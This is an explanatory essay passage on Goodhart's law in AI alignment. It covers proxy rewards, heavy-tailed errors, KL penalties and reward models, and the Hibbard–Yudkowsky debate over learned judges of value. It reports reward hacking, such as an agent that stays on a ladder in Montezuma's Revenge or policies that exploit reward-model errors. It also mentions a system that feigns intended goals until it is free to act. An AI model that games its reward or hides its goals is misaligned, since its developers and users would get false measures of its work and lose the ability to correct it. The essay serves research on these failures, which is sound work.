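Neth makes clear that his results describe the state the world approaches in the long run, but not how quickly it gets there. A harmful final state might be a week or a thousand years away, and an optimiser that stops early may leave things better than they were at the start. The target might also fall from the first step, since the optimiser could give up beauty before using up its spare resources.

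### Can a real system trade one feature for another?

Neth shows that the omitted-features theorem covers smiles as a proxy for happiness, even though a smile is a sign of happiness rather than one of its ingredients. The proof requires the proxy to rise with the features it contains, but the target may depend on entirely different features.

The proof also requires that the optimiser can reduce happiness while keeping every smile, and that doing so frees resources. The cost function therefore lets the optimiser save resources from the start by producing the same smiles with less happiness. Yudkowsky expected a system to gain this ability only as its powers grew, and the theorem can't show that a particular system has it.

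Another NeurIPS referee objected that the model assumes an agent able to rearrange everything people care about, whereas engineers build systems for narrow tasks and test each objective. This objection is weaker for an AI agent with many tools. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* argues that as tools are added, the share of what matters that evaluation covers shrinks towards zero, because combinations of tools multiply while evaluation effort grows at most in proportion to the number of tools. That conclusion assumes that new combinations keep creating new aspects of quality to check. It would be too pessimistic if a person could judge most combinations by looking at the finished work.

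Even a powerful agent may not control everything. Neth notes that outside events could keep a feature the proxy omits from falling to its minimum, although he thinks it unwise to count on them.

The proxy is also fixed in this model. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that updating it regularly can produce steady improvement if the robot changes the world slowly enough between updates. As a third referee observed, their method for choosing each new proxy requires knowing the true target. Neth finds serious problems with this and other remedies.

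### A proxy that omits nothing

A learned reward model may respond to everything people care about and still get some cases wrong. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study proxies that agree with the target in almost every state. They call a proxy catastrophic if optimising it strongly enough always drives the target to its lowest possible value.

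In one example, an agent controls two railway switches as two trains approach a junction. People assign a value of 0.9 to letting both trains go straight, 0.7 to turning only one of them, 0.4 to turning only the other, and 0 to turning both, which causes a crash. A proxy could match the first three values exactly but assign 1.0 to the crash, so an agent that maximised it would cause the crash.

Cross and colleagues prove that the same thing is possible in any finite world where states differ in value and people regard none as perfect, even if the proxy is wrong about only one state. If people do regard some states as perfect, the proxy must be wrong about all of those and at least one other, because otherwise a perfect state would still share the top score. Twenty switches with two positions each have more than a million settings, so a proxy with an error rate of one in a million could still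 be catastrophic.

These results prove that such a proxy can exist, but they don't prove that training would produce one. A single error might just as easily make a mediocre setting look slightly worse, which would do no harm. By contrast, Neth's result under Actual Balance applies to every proxy that omits the relevant feature.

### Objectives that score only outcomes

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information a designer would have to give a highly capable agent to prevent a disaster. In their model, an outcome is a complete course of events, and the environment determines how likely each outcome is under each policy. Their main result uses five assumptions:

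- The reward depends only on the outcome and not on how the agent brought it about. Marklund and colleagues call such objectives consequentialist.
- The designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about the environment and never revises it.
- The agent knows the environment and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.
- The true value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other.
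- The true values of outcomes are independent of what the agent is able to bring about.

The designer's task is like writing a list of wishes. She names an excellent outcome, but the agent probably cannot attain it, so she needs a second choice, then a third, until one is attainable. If each named outcome has at most a probability p of being attainable, the list needs roughly 1/p entries. With a shorter list, the agent will probably be unable to attain any of them and will pursue an outcome she has told it nothing about.

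If the proxy equals the best estimate of the true reward given the designer's information, the formal result requires her instructions to contain at least D/p bits, where D measures how far the agent's performance exceeds what it could achieve by optimising an arbitrary objective. If p were one in a trillion and D were 0.7, the designer would need 700 billion bits, and a choice between two outcomes supplies at most one bit.

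Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two baselines. Contemporary value is the best expected result of a policy chosen without any information about the environment or people's preferences. Primordial value is the best expected result of an agent that understands the environment but optimises an objective unrelated to those preferences. In the situations they consider, primordial value is far lower than contemporary value. They call an outcome catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold between the two.

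They use a humanoid robot to illustrate the difference between behaving at random and competently pursuing a random objective. If an untrained network moves the robot's joints at random, the robot falls over and lies there, lacking the competence to cause large-scale harm. A superintelligent robot with a random objective would do everything in its power to achieve it, and the result might look nothing like the world people know.

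Random behaviour is safe in the model largely by definition, because the threshold for catastrophe can't be higher than contemporary value. How well this describes reality depends on what the system already controls. Marklund and colleagues argue that if a coding agent for an electricity grid made random changes to the code, they would seldom get past human review. But if the agent directly controlled the switches, random commands might cause a blackout.

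### Why limited capability can help

A second theorem concerns an agent that stays close to the uninformed policies. It begins with P₀, which gives equal probability to each of the best policies available without information. It then chooses the distribution P that maximises

λ × (expected proxy reward) − KL(P ‖ P₀).

The solution follows the rule that Gans used for his three answers, except that here a larger λ means harder optimisation.

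For a very small λ, the change in true value is approximately λ times the covariance between proxy and true value across the policies in P₀, so a proxy with even a slight positive covariance helps at first. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any positive number of bits, there is a proxy within that limit and a λ that together give a better expected result than contemporary value. The only other condition is that some of the uninformed policies may turn out to be better than others.

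The gain may be tiny, and the theorem doesn't show how to find the right λ in practice. But it explains how a proxy can be useful to a weak optimiser and disastrous for a strong one. An agent that stays near the starting point needs only a rough idea of which ordinary policies are better, but one optimising at full strength needs to know the value of outcomes that no ordinary policy would reach.

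The least realistic assumption is that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of another. Human preferences follow patterns, so a designer who conveys that killing everyone is bad rules out a vast number of outcomes in a few words, provided the agent generalises as she does. In that case, the bound could be far too high. It remains relevant to outcomes so unfamiliar that the agent no longer generalises as she does.

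Actual training also differs from the theoretical model. Developers often train a language model partly by having it imitate people, which scores its actions directly. They can also revise a reward model and often stop training early. Marklund and colleagues leave open whether a system deployed with fixed parameters would behave as if it were still optimising an objective.

### Treating means as ends

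A proxy can also fail because it rewards progress towards a goal as well as the goal itself. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) show this in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* with a three-state example. The common state has a reward of 0, the intermediate state has a reward of −1 per step, and the goal state has a large reward, M. After reaching the goal, the agent returns to the common state. At each step, an attempt to leave the common state succeeds with only a small probability, ε. The agent can stay in the intermediate state indefinitely.

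People want the agent to keep moving and collect M as often as it can. If M = 20 and ε = 0.01, the formula gives this policy an average reward of about 0.19 per step. Suppose the proxy is correct everywhere except in the intermediate state, where it gives a reward of 1 as credit for being close to the goal. An agent that keeps moving then earns an average proxy reward of about 0.21, while one that stays in the intermediate state earns 1. An agent that maximises the proxy therefore stays there permanently, and its true average reward is −1, the worst possible. Any proxy reward above 0.2 for that state, which is 1% of the reward for the goal, would produce the same behaviour.

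Such credit can enter a reward model through ordinary human choices, because people consider what is likely to happen next. Someone who dislikes vegetables may still pick them over ice cream for their health. A common method of reward learning shows people short clips of behaviour and assumes that they judge each clip only by the rewards within it. Marklund and colleagues prove that when the clips are one step long, this method can learn the long-term promise of each state instead of its immediate reward, even with unlimited data.

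Something similar happened in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player must climb a ladder on the way to a key. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent on a learned reward, and the agent stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues attribute this to a reward model that rewarded the agent for being in a promising position.

Their theorem covers only the three-state example, and they expect their exact definition of the error to be too strict for real systems. The failure also seems to require an environment where the agent can rarely reach the goal but can repeatedly collect credit for approaching it. They imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that earns credit whenever a patient resists a compulsion for a minute. A cured patient would leave and provide no more credit, so the therapist might repeat the one-minute exercise forever.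 Its provider would presumably notice and fix this, but another intermediate step could then cause the same problem. Rewards for progress are not always harmful, however. Marklund and colleagues note that Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 how to construct such rewards without changing which policies are best.

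## The view that failure depends on how large the rare errors are

The theorems on omitted features assume that an optimiser can raise the score at the target's expense. Without such a trade-off, it is surprisingly hard to construct a case in which optimising a proxy does harm. John Wentworth, who writes on AI alignment, describes this difficulty in *Constructing Goodhart*. Garrabrant had asked for a simple mathematical model in which optimising something close to the real objective gives a worse result than not optimising at all.

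When a score equals the target plus random noise, selecting harder on the score still improves the target on average under a wide range of assumptions, so such a score is a poor example of a proxy separating from its target. In an answer to Garrabrant's question that Wentworth quotes, John Maxwell wrote that if the noise is unrelated to the target and "roughly constant in magnitude", "you're still best off maximizing the heck out of that proxy".

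A short calculation supports him. Suppose the score never differs from the target by more than ε for any available option. At worst, the score underrates the best option by ε and overrates the chosen one by ε, so maximising the score loses at most 2ε of the target. A serious failure therefore requires a large error on at least one available option, though such errors can be very rare. For errors that are independent of the target, Thomas (2023) concludes in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* that people should not optimise too hard if very large errors are common enough, but can go "full speed ahead" if they are sufficiently rare.

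### Two proxies with the same correlation

The difference lies in the tail of the error distribution, or how quickly errors become less likely as they get larger. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) uses the standard definition, in which an error X is heavy-tailed if P(X > x) falls more slowly than any exponential curve as x increases. Formally, e^(sx) × P(X > x) must grow without limit as x increases, for every s > 0.

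The normal distribution is light-tailed. A standard normal variable exceeds 10 less than once in 10²² draws. Student's t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom is also bell-shaped, but its tail falls only as fast as 1/x³, and a variable with this distribution exceeds 10 about once in 940 draws.

The table compares three proxies, using calculations that do not come from the sources. In each case, the target V has a standard normal distribution and the score is U = V + X, where the error X is independent of V. Each entry is the expected value of V for a candidate whose score is exactly at the cutoff for the top tenth, top hundredth and so on.

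| Score that only this share of candidates reach | Normal error, variance 1 | Normal error, variance 3 | Student t error, variance 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.87 |
| 1 in 100 | 1.64 | 1.16 | 0.84 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.19 | 1.55 | 0.39 |
| 1 in a million | 3.36 | 2.38 | 0.04 |

The last two columns describe proxies with the same error variance and the same 0.5 correlation with the target. At the one-in-ten score, the heavy-tailed proxy looks better because most of its errors are small. Its expected target peaks at about 1.0, at a score that roughly one candidate in thirty exceeds, then falls almost to zero, the average for unselected candidates, as the score rises. Comparing the two proxies by choosing from small groups would therefore favour the heavy-tailed one, which is the worse choice for a large search.

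The most likely explanation of a very high score depends on the kind of error. If the target and the error are both normal with variance 1, the one-in-a-million score is about 6.7. A candidate could reach it with an average target and an error of 6.7, but an even split of 3.36 each is about 80,000 times more likely, because under a normal distribution one very extreme value is much rarer than two moderately extreme ones. Much of the score therefore reflects real quality.

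With Student t errors, the one-in-a-million score is about 103, and no realistic target value accounts for much of it. A target value of 3 is 90 times less likely than a value of 0, but it only reduces the error needed from 103 to 100, and an error of 100 is only about 13 per cent more likely. A huge score therefore most likely comes from an ordinary candidate with a huge error.

### How the link weakens

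El-Mhamdi and Hoang work out how several kinds of error behave as selection becomes stricter. They keep only the top share α of candidates by score and calculate the correlation between score and target within that group as α approaches zero. Most of their results assume that error and target are independent.

When the target and the error are both normally distributed, the correlation between proxy and target within the selected group falls to zero extremely slowly as selection gets stricter. By one rough rule, a proxy with an overall correlation of 0.99 stays informative until selection reaches about the top one in 50 billion.

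Suppose the target is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error is exponentially distributed. Beyond a certain threshold, stricter selection neither raises nor lowers the expected target of the selected candidates. This is because an exponential distribution is memoryless, meaning that once an error is known to exceed some value, the expected excess is the same whatever that value is. If the average error is 0.1, the expected target levels off at about 0.9.

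Power-law errors, whose probability density falls as x^(−β), are worse. As selection gets stronger, the expected target rises, then drops sharply back to its unselected average, and on the way the correlation between score and target within the selected group becomes negative. With β = 4, for example, errors above a given value average 1.5 times that value. If the pass mark is 10, a candidate with a target of 1 needs an error of at least 9, so those who pass score 1 + 13.5 = 14.5 on average. A candidate with a target of 0 needs an error of at least 10, so those who pass score 15 on average. The correlation becomes negative because worse candidates pass less often but tend to score higher when they do.

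If the target also has a power-law tail, the result depends on which tail is heavier. When the target's tail is heavier, the correlation between proxy and target among the top-scoring options goes to 1, so the proxy becomes more reliable as optimisation gets stronger. This can happen where a few options are far better than the rest. When the error's tail is much heavier, the correlation turns negative.

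El-Mhamdi and Hoang draw a cautious rule from the cases with thick tails: stop selecting when the fraction kept, α, falls to the ratio of the error's standard deviation to the target's. For a correlation of 0.9, that means keeping about the top 49 per cent, and for 0.99 the top 14 per cent. Safely choosing the top 1 per cent would require a correlation of 0.99995, which few measures of anything people care about come near. The rule is only a rough guide. In one of their examples with two power laws, it would stop at the top one in 256, although the harm begins near the top one in four million.

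### Benign, weak and strong

El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the effect strong when the correlation among top scores is negative. The later paper *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* also considers what happens to the target, and its definitions more clearly distinguish a useless proxy from a ruinous one.

| Regime | What happens as selection on the score becomes stricter | Example |
|---|---|---|
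| No Goodhart effect | Score and target stay positively correlated, and the expected target approaches its maximum | Power-law target, error with a thinner power-law tail |
| Benign | The correlation goes to zero, but the expected target still approaches its maximum | Normal target and normal error |
| Weak | The expected target stays below some level short of its maximum | Normal target and independent Student t error |
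| Strong | The expected target approaches its minimum | Errors that grow as the target falls |

In the benign regime, a proxy can stop being informative and still be worth maximising. The candidates with the highest scores are all excellent, even though small differences in their scores are almost no guide to which is better.

Under the newer definitions, the power-law error with an evenly spread target counts as weak, because the target returns to its average and falls no further. The result that Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic is also weak, since they mean only that the model does no better than it did before optimisation. That would disappoint a company that paid for the training, but it is far less harmful than an AI filling the galaxy with molecular smiley faces.

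### Why harm needs more than independent noise

Independent errors cannot make the expected target lower than it would be under random choice, however heavy their tail. A candidate with a higher target needs a smaller error to reach any given score. Any procedure that favours higher scores, including best-of-N and the exponential formula in Gans's example, therefore favours higher targets too, or at worst leaves their distribution unchanged. The correlation can still turn negative within the selected group, and very strict selection can do worse than moderate selection.

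A fall below that level requires errors that are related to the target, as they are in Gans's three answers. Subtracting quality from proxy score gives an error of −0.28 for the good answer, −0.12 for the middling one and +0.24 for the bad one. All three errors are small, and a distribution with only three possible values has no real tail. Selection still gives a bad result because the error is largest where the quality is lowest.

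Dependence alone is not enough for harm. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* treats the case where target and error are jointly normal and may be correlated. If a is the target's variance, b the error's variance and c their covariance, then for a high threshold m

E[V | U > m] ≈ m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

The paper assumes a > b, which makes the fraction positive, so the target keeps rising with the threshold. A negative covariance can even help, because if the error tends to lower good candidates' scores, a candidate who still scores high must be very good. The fraction could be negative only if c were below −a, but then the score and the target would be negatively correlated from the start, and nobody would have adopted the score as a proxy. Within this family, then, a positive correlation in testing guarantees that harder selection will not reverse the link.

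The paper's other model gives the opposite result. The target follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1, and each candidate's error tends to be larger when its target is smaller. Among candidates whose error exceeds x, the average target is

(η/x)^(b−1),

where η is the smallest possible error and b now sets how quickly the overall tail falls. For errors above 10η, the average target is 0.01 if b = 3 and 0.0001 if b = 5. Selection on the score picks out these large errors, and the expected target goes to zero, its minimum.

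The lighter tail gives the faster collapse, which contradicts the simple advice to prefer light-tailed errors. This happens because the tail here comes from the dependence between error and target. For any fixed target, very large errors are rarer than under an exponential distribution. They appear in the population only because some candidates have targets close to zero, and with a lighter tail, the target must be even closer to zero to produce an error of a given size.

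El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a worse example, in which the expected target goes to minus infinity as selection becomes stricter. The error has the same variance and a mean of zero for every value of the target, so checking both would not reveal the problem. Only the tail changes, becoming slightly heavier as the target gets worse. Strict selection therefore favours the candidates with the heaviest-tailed errors, which are also the worst candidates.

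Removing error from only some candidates can also make a proxy less useful at high scores. Kwa and colleagues describe a standard normal target with an error that is normal, with mean 0 and variance 4, for candidates whose target value is between −1 and 1. All other candidates have no error. If every candidate's error had variance 4, the expected target would be one fifth of the score and would grow without limit. In their example, an extremely high score almost always belongs to a candidate in the middle range with a large positive error, because the best candidates have no error to raise their scores. Kwa and colleagues give the limit of the expected target as 0, but direct calculation gives 1, since candidates near the top of the middle range need less positive error to reach a given score. With either limit, the expected target stops growing. Each error in this example averages zero and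 has a light tail, so those two properties are not enough unless the error is also independent of the target.

Garrabrant gives an even simpler case in *The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse*, a post he later replaced with an updated version. The score is a whole number from 0 to 1,000, with each value equally likely. The target equals the score, except that it is 0 when the score is 1,000. The correlation between them is 0.994, but maximising the score gives the worst possible target value. Knowing the typical error would not help predict this, because the only error is at the score the search selects.

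### Where dependent errors come from

Wentworth's own solution to the problem of constructing Goodhart's law identifies one source of dependence. He uses the story of a Soviet nail factory that had a target for the number of nails and produced huge quantities of tiny, useless ones. The economic value of the nails depends on their number, size and strength. The number of machines affects value only through the number of nails, so the nail count is a good guide to how many machines to buy. But the shape of the mould affects both number and size, so a manager who chooses moulds by nail count will choose smaller ones.

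In his account, a proxy is therefore safe when the decision affects the target only through the proxy. Otherwise, optimising the proxy can harm the target in other ways. But a factory that starts with a randomly chosen mould might still benefit at first from maximising the number of nails it makes. If the mould makes giant nails, shrinking it lets the factory make more nails of a more useful size.

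Wentworth thinks real organisations rarely start from such a point. People have usually already made the improvements that make nothing else worse, so only trade-offs remain, such as making more nails by making them smaller or weaker. Economists call such a state Pareto-optimal. Raising the proxy from there must harm something else, as in Neth's example once the spare resources had run out. The total effect may still be positive for a while, for example in a factory with a culture of needless perfectionism, but continued pressure to raise the proxy eventually pushes the organisation past the best balance.

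The nail count overrates a factory more as its nails get smaller. The independence assumption rules out this kind of error. The assumption fits a judge whose mood varies from day to day much better than it fits a score that people or machines can raise by giving up something the score does not measure.

### What a KL penalty does not prevent

Developers who train a language model against a reward model usually subtract from the reward a penalty that grows with the model's KL divergence from a reference policy. They hope that a policy close to the reference will mostly produce outputs on which the reward model is accurate.

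Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then for any reward level, however high, and any KL divergence from the reference policy, however small, there is a policy that exceeds that level and stays within that divergence. They construct it by moving a little probability onto outputs with enormous rewards. The theorem applies to language models because each token extends the text and the reward depends only on the finished text. Any reweighting of finished texts by their reward therefore corresponds to some way of choosing tokens one at a time.

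If rewards under the reference policy follow the Student t distribution, a small KL divergence is enough to raise the average reward substantially. The paper doesn't include this calculation either. Raising the share of outputs with rewards above 1,000 from about one in a billion to one in a hundred increases the average reward by about 15, with a KL divergence of about 0.15 nats. Raising the share with rewards above a million to one in 100,000 instead gives about the same increase, with a divergence of only 0.0003 nats. If the rewards were normal with the same variance, an increase of 15 would require at least 37.5 nats.

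In the version with the smaller divergence, 99,999 outputs in 100,000 are what the reference policy would have produced. If the target is light-tailed, its average can hardly have changed. For a standard normal target, a divergence of 0.0003 nats allows the average to change by at most about 0.02 in either direction. Users therefore notice no difference, even though the reported reward is extremely high. This part of the argument does not require the error and the target to be independent.

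The limit of 0.02 also limits how far the target can fall, provided that disasters are as rare as a normal distribution implies. If the target has a heavy lower tail, the same theorem applies with the sign reversed, and a policy extremely close to the reference policy could have a terrible average outcome because it occasionally produces an immensely damaging output.

The theorem establishes that such policies exist, but training might not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that, as the penalty weakens, both the reward and the KL divergence will grow, in which case the target may grow too. They worry more about the common practice of holding the divergence fixed during training. In their simple model, the system can adjust the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it exploits the reward model and how extreme each exploit is. Once the reward from exploits is very large,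 the system loses little reward by lowering the quality of its ordinary answers, and doing so lets it exploit the reward model further within the same divergence.

Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the target, and the target has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty can raise the expected target as high as one likes. Under slightly stronger conditions, they find a similar contrast between light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors for a process that accepts any output above a reward threshold. The danger from heavy tails is therefore not specific to KL divergence.

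A developer could remove the heavy tail by capping the reward, which sometimes works well. Researchers working on Atari games normally limit each change in score to between −1 and 1. But Kwa and colleagues point out that a trading system with capped rewards would be penalised no more for a ruinous loss than for a large one. El-Mhamdi and Hoang consider combining several measures with independent errors. A plain average keeps the heaviest tail, so they recommend methods from robust statistics that limit the influence of extreme values. Neither remedy addresses an error like the one in Gans's example, where every score lies between 0.48 and 0.64.

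### The tails of two reward models

Kwa and colleagues also studied real reward models, choosing two open ones with respectable results on a standard benchmark: a Pythia-based model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha, with 7 billion. Each model scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens. Starling also scored 16,000 texts written by the chat model Llama 7B-chat.

The small model's rewards on random tokens looked roughly normal, as did Starling's on the texts from Llama. Starling's rewards on random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues give more weight to the Llama texts because a chat model is a more realistic starting point for training than random tokens.

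Random sampling rarely finds extreme cases, so they also searched for high-reward sequences with a method for finding adversarial inputs. The best sequence it found for Starling had a reward of only 2.24, and Llama would almost never produce it. A policy that used this sequence for 1 per cent of its answers would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. The search therefore found no sequence that would let a policy greatly increase its average reward with little KL divergence, as the theorem describes.

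This is evidence against one kind of failure in these two models. If Starling's rewards had followed the Student t distribution, the largest of 16,000 would typically have been about 15 standard deviations above the average, and the researchers would almost certainly have noticed it. But a sample of 16,000 could easily miss a class of outputs that appears once in a million texts. The researchers note that there are more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, far too many to search.

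Moreover, the researchers measured the reward, but the theory concerns the error. A light-tailed reward strongly suggests a light-tailed error, although in unusual cases a heavy-tailed target and a heavy-tailed error could cancel. It is not evidence that the target and the error are independent. Kwa and colleagues think dependence probably explains why other researchers have observed overoptimisation in reward models even though the tails look light. An output selected for a high error may score well because of features that people actively dislike. They also acknowledge that those other reward models may have had heavier tails.

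### Is the strong regime the default?

Maier and colleagues draw a much more pessimistic conclusion from the same mathematics. They argue that the strong regime is a plausible default for general-purpose AI under continued optimisation, and that avoiding it requires an error with a thinner tail than the target's. Human preferences are complex and depend on context, so a proxy leaves many dimensions unconstrained. The error can grow along any of them, which makes a thin tail unlikely. Developers cannot check the tail, because measuring the error would require the target, which they cannot write down. Maier and colleagues conclude that developers need a principled limit on optimisation, because nobody can find in advance the point at which it becomes harmful.

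Their point about measurement holds for the extreme tail. People can compare a score with careful human judgement on ordinary outputs, but the rare outputs that decide the outcome are hard to find and may be hard to judge. Not knowing the tail's shape is a good reason for caution, but it does not make a heavy tail more likely than a light one. The only tails that Kwa and colleagues measured looked light.

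The argument that a heavy tail leads to active harm is weaker. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems cover only particular families of distributions, but they still treat the relative thickness of the tails as the main determinant of the regime. How the error relates to the target matters at least as much as how large the error can become. If the error is independent of the target, a heavy tail can at worst return the target to its unselected average. If the error depends on the target, the target can collapse even when the tails are light or bounded, as happens with Gans's answers and Garrabrant's thousand numbers.

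Their remark about unconstrained dimensions supports their conclusion better than the theorems on tails do. If a system can raise its score by giving up things the proxy ignores, the errors will grow as the target falls, as they did with the nails. This argument requires that the system be able to make such trades, as does Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem. It would hold even if every error had a modest upper limit.

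El-Mhamdi and Hoang suspect that feedback between an algorithm and its users can also make a proxy fail, because such loops often produce heavy tails. In their simulation, a recommender adjusts its suggestions after a user says whether the content should go up or down on some scale. The user's stated preference drifts towards what they have already seen. The proxy is the satisfaction predicted by a model of the user that underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 settings of the recommender's step size, the proxy and target had a correlation of 0.8. The setting that scored highest on the target achieved 56,539 points of satisfaction, while the one that scored highest on the proxy achieved only 986.

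The two settings were close, with step sizes of 0.31 and 0.19. El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not offer the simulation as compelling evidence about real systems, and its satisfaction formula favours near-perfect matches so heavily that small misses greatly reduce the score. But the proxy's error was ordinary, a wrong estimate of a single number describing the user, and it left the overall correlation high enough that many designers would have accepted the proxy.

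## The view that a learned judge of human values would carry over

A third view is that crude proxies fail under strong optimisation, but machine learning will produce better ones. A network that had learned to judge human happiness from enough examples might classify unfamiliar cases at least as well as people do. A more powerful system would then have few errors to exploit. Hibbard defended an early form of this view in his dispute with Yudkowsky over molecular smiley faces.

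### Hibbard's replies

In June 2006, Hibbard argued that engineers who could build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser of faces, voices and body language more accurate than any person. He reasoned that the recogniser would not confuse a tiny picture with a human being, since people can easily tell them apart. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), he called the scenario contradictory because it needs a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not intelligent enough to tell a smiley from a face.

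He had also stopped proposing the fixed recogniser that Yudkowsky's argument assumed. In a 2004 design, one set of learning processes recognises people and their happiness, and is reinforced by the agreement of the people it currently recognises. A second set learns how to act, and is reinforced by the happiness that the first set detects. The first set never stops learning, so it could adapt as the machine changed the world.

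Yudkowsky replied to Hibbard a week later that telling two images apart is a different ability from classifying them. Any difference in their pixels is enough to tell two images apart, but classifying them takes information that the images don't contain, because nothing in a photograph of a tank marks it as a good example. If the army researchers had wanted to detect cloudy days, the same photographs and labels might have given them a tank detector, and that would have looked like the stupid mistake instead.

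Yudkowsky's counting argument about labelled smiles applies here too. A rule that accepts only human smiles and one that also accepts molecular smileys can both fit the same labels perfectly, and more computing power does not help choose between them. He wrote that a network the size of a planet would have failed on the tanks in the same way.

This resolves the alleged contradiction, since a machine could tell smileys from faces without error and still count both, but it doesn't show that training would produce the wrong rule. Hibbard had asked Yudkowsky to consider a machine that recognised emotions as accurately as any human, and Yudkowsky replied that a better wording was "classify in the same way humans do". Under that wording, they disagreed about whether engineers could obtain such a classifier and how far beyond its training examples it would stay accurate.

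### The error Hibbard admitted

Six years later, in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) identified a different fault in his plan. He wrote that the machine would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. By then he had refined the target to the "long-term life satisfaction" of all other intelligent minds. He credited Marcus Hutter and Daniel Dewey with describing the general problem, and considered the argument about smiley faces moot.

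The admitted error would remain even with perfect recognition. Suppose a machine measures satisfaction perfectly and alters people's brains until they are content with very little. Its measurements are still correct, because the altered people really are satisfied, though the plan might have horrified them beforehand. Continued learning could make matters worse, because in the 2004 design the altered people would supply the agreement that trains the recogniser.

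The machine would therefore need a judge of whole plans, including plans that change the people whose happiness it measures, rather than just a better judge of happiness. Such a judge is much harder to learn from examples, and the case for the third view now depends on how well networks have learned other hard things.

### What networks learned about faces

Yudkowsky's counting argument made the outcome depend entirely on the learning method's bias, and deep learning has since shown that this bias can be very good. One speaker in *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a dialogue about AI risk, points out that the vast majority of possible programs neither write fluent English nor produce photorealistic pictures, yet training found GPT-4 and the image generator Midjourney. The speaker therefore sees no theoretical barrier to learning a "good person" function from data.

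Board games offer a similar case. In 2008, Yudkowsky cited the idea of training a neural network on winning and losing chess games as an example of a naive hope. Eight years later, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo included a network that could choose moves without any search and, playing this way, won 85 per cent of its games against Pachi, an open-source program that ran 100,000 simulations per move. The full AlphaGo also used search, so the network accounted for only part of its strength.

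Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, applied this record to human values. Yudkowsky had argued that value is fragile because leaving out one component, such as boredom, could ruin the future: a machine might replay a single perfect moment forever. Grace replied that faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose doesn't look human. A child who draws from memory may forget the nose, but a network trained on photographs doesn't. She displayed eight faces from a website that generates portraits of people who do not exist, chosen without cherry-picking, and all had the usual features. (She did once see a face made of neon green goo.)

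She thinks forgetting boredom is the kind of mistake people make when they write down human values from memory. A network that learned values from a lot of data would make smaller, different errors. She calls the distance between the learned values and human values d, and asks whether d is small enough rather than zero. More data reduces d. People also seem to learn their values partly from examples, so the differences between people's values may be similar in size to d.

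Grace describes one danger that more data might not remove. Training might produce a system that has quite different goals, understands its situation, and pretends to have the intended goals until it is free to act. In that case d could be arbitrarily large.

Other critics thought the comparison with faces was irrelevant because they doubted that an advanced AI would care about human values, not that it would understand them. But a system can "learn values" in two senses. It may learn what people want as part of its general picture of the world, which gives it no reason to act accordingly. Or engineers may first train a judge of human values and then use its output as the system's goal. Hibbard proposed the second, so evidence about learned judges does bear on his plan. For it to work, engineers would need a good judge while they could still change the system's goals.

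### The most face-like image

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, conceded to Grace that networks can produce ordinary faces, but replied that when asked for the most face-like image possible, they produce one that does not look human.

His test concerns networks that score images, such as a classifier that returns a number for how strongly an image resembles a face. Anyone with access to the network can start from random pixels and adjust them repeatedly to raise that number. By the mid-2010s, researchers had used this kind of search to make abstract patterns that were classified with high confidence as familiar objects. They had also found changes to photographs that were invisible to people but altered the classifier's output. Google's DeepDream pictures, with eyes and animal parts growing out of clouds, came from the same technique.

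Jacob Cannell objected that image generators do not work this way. A diffusion model, the usual kind, starts from random noise and removes it in steps until it has a picture that could have come from its training data. A classifier may steer the process towards faces, but the model also steers it towards pictures that resemble real ones. The portraits Grace used came from an older design, a generative adversarial network, in which a generator makes images and a discriminator is trained to tell them from photographs. That generator also produces typical images. Setting all its random inputs to zero, the middle of their range, produces an ordinary face.

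A calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on the procedure. Suppose that one image in ten is an ordinary photograph of a face, which the classifier gives a probability of 0.99 of being a face. One image in a billion is a meaningless pattern, which it gives 0.9999. The generator produces each image with a probability proportional to

(how common the image is) × (the classifier's probability)^w,

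where w is the strength of the steering.

| Procedure | Meaningless patterns for each ordinary face |
|---|---|
| Sampling with w = 1 | About 1 in 100 million |
| Sampling with w = 1,850 | About 1 |
| Sampling with w = 3,000 | About 90,000 |
| Taking the image with the highest score | Always a pattern |

The classifier is the same in every row. The formula is the one Gans used for his three answers, with the logarithm of the classifier's probability as the score and w in place of 1/λ. Cannell's generators therefore work as mild optimisers weighted strongly towards the familiar, while Soares was describing the limit of hard optimisation, so each was right about the procedure he had in mind.

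They still disagreed about which procedure a powerful AI would resemble. Soares's defenders argued that people want such a system for results better than typical ones. Someone who wants an outstanding essay, for example, needs a judge that is still accurate when rating exceptional essays. A generator can produce good faces by staying close to familiar examples, because faces are common in photographs, but a cure for a new disease or a good distant future may resemble nothing in the training data. One defender predicted that a generator trained on every kind of image except faces, then steered by a face classifier, would produce nightmarish faces. That would be a fair test of the analogy, since the generator would have no familiar faces to imitate.

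Cannell thought a planner could work like an image generator, sampling plausible courses of action and favouring those with good outcomes. As the system began to generate stranger futures, engineers could retrain both the generator and the judge on them. He acknowledged that giving the judge more influence in existing planners of this type produces plans that score higher but are less realistic. Retraining the judge also requires someone to label the strange futures correctly, and people are far better at recognising faces than at judging unfamiliar plans.

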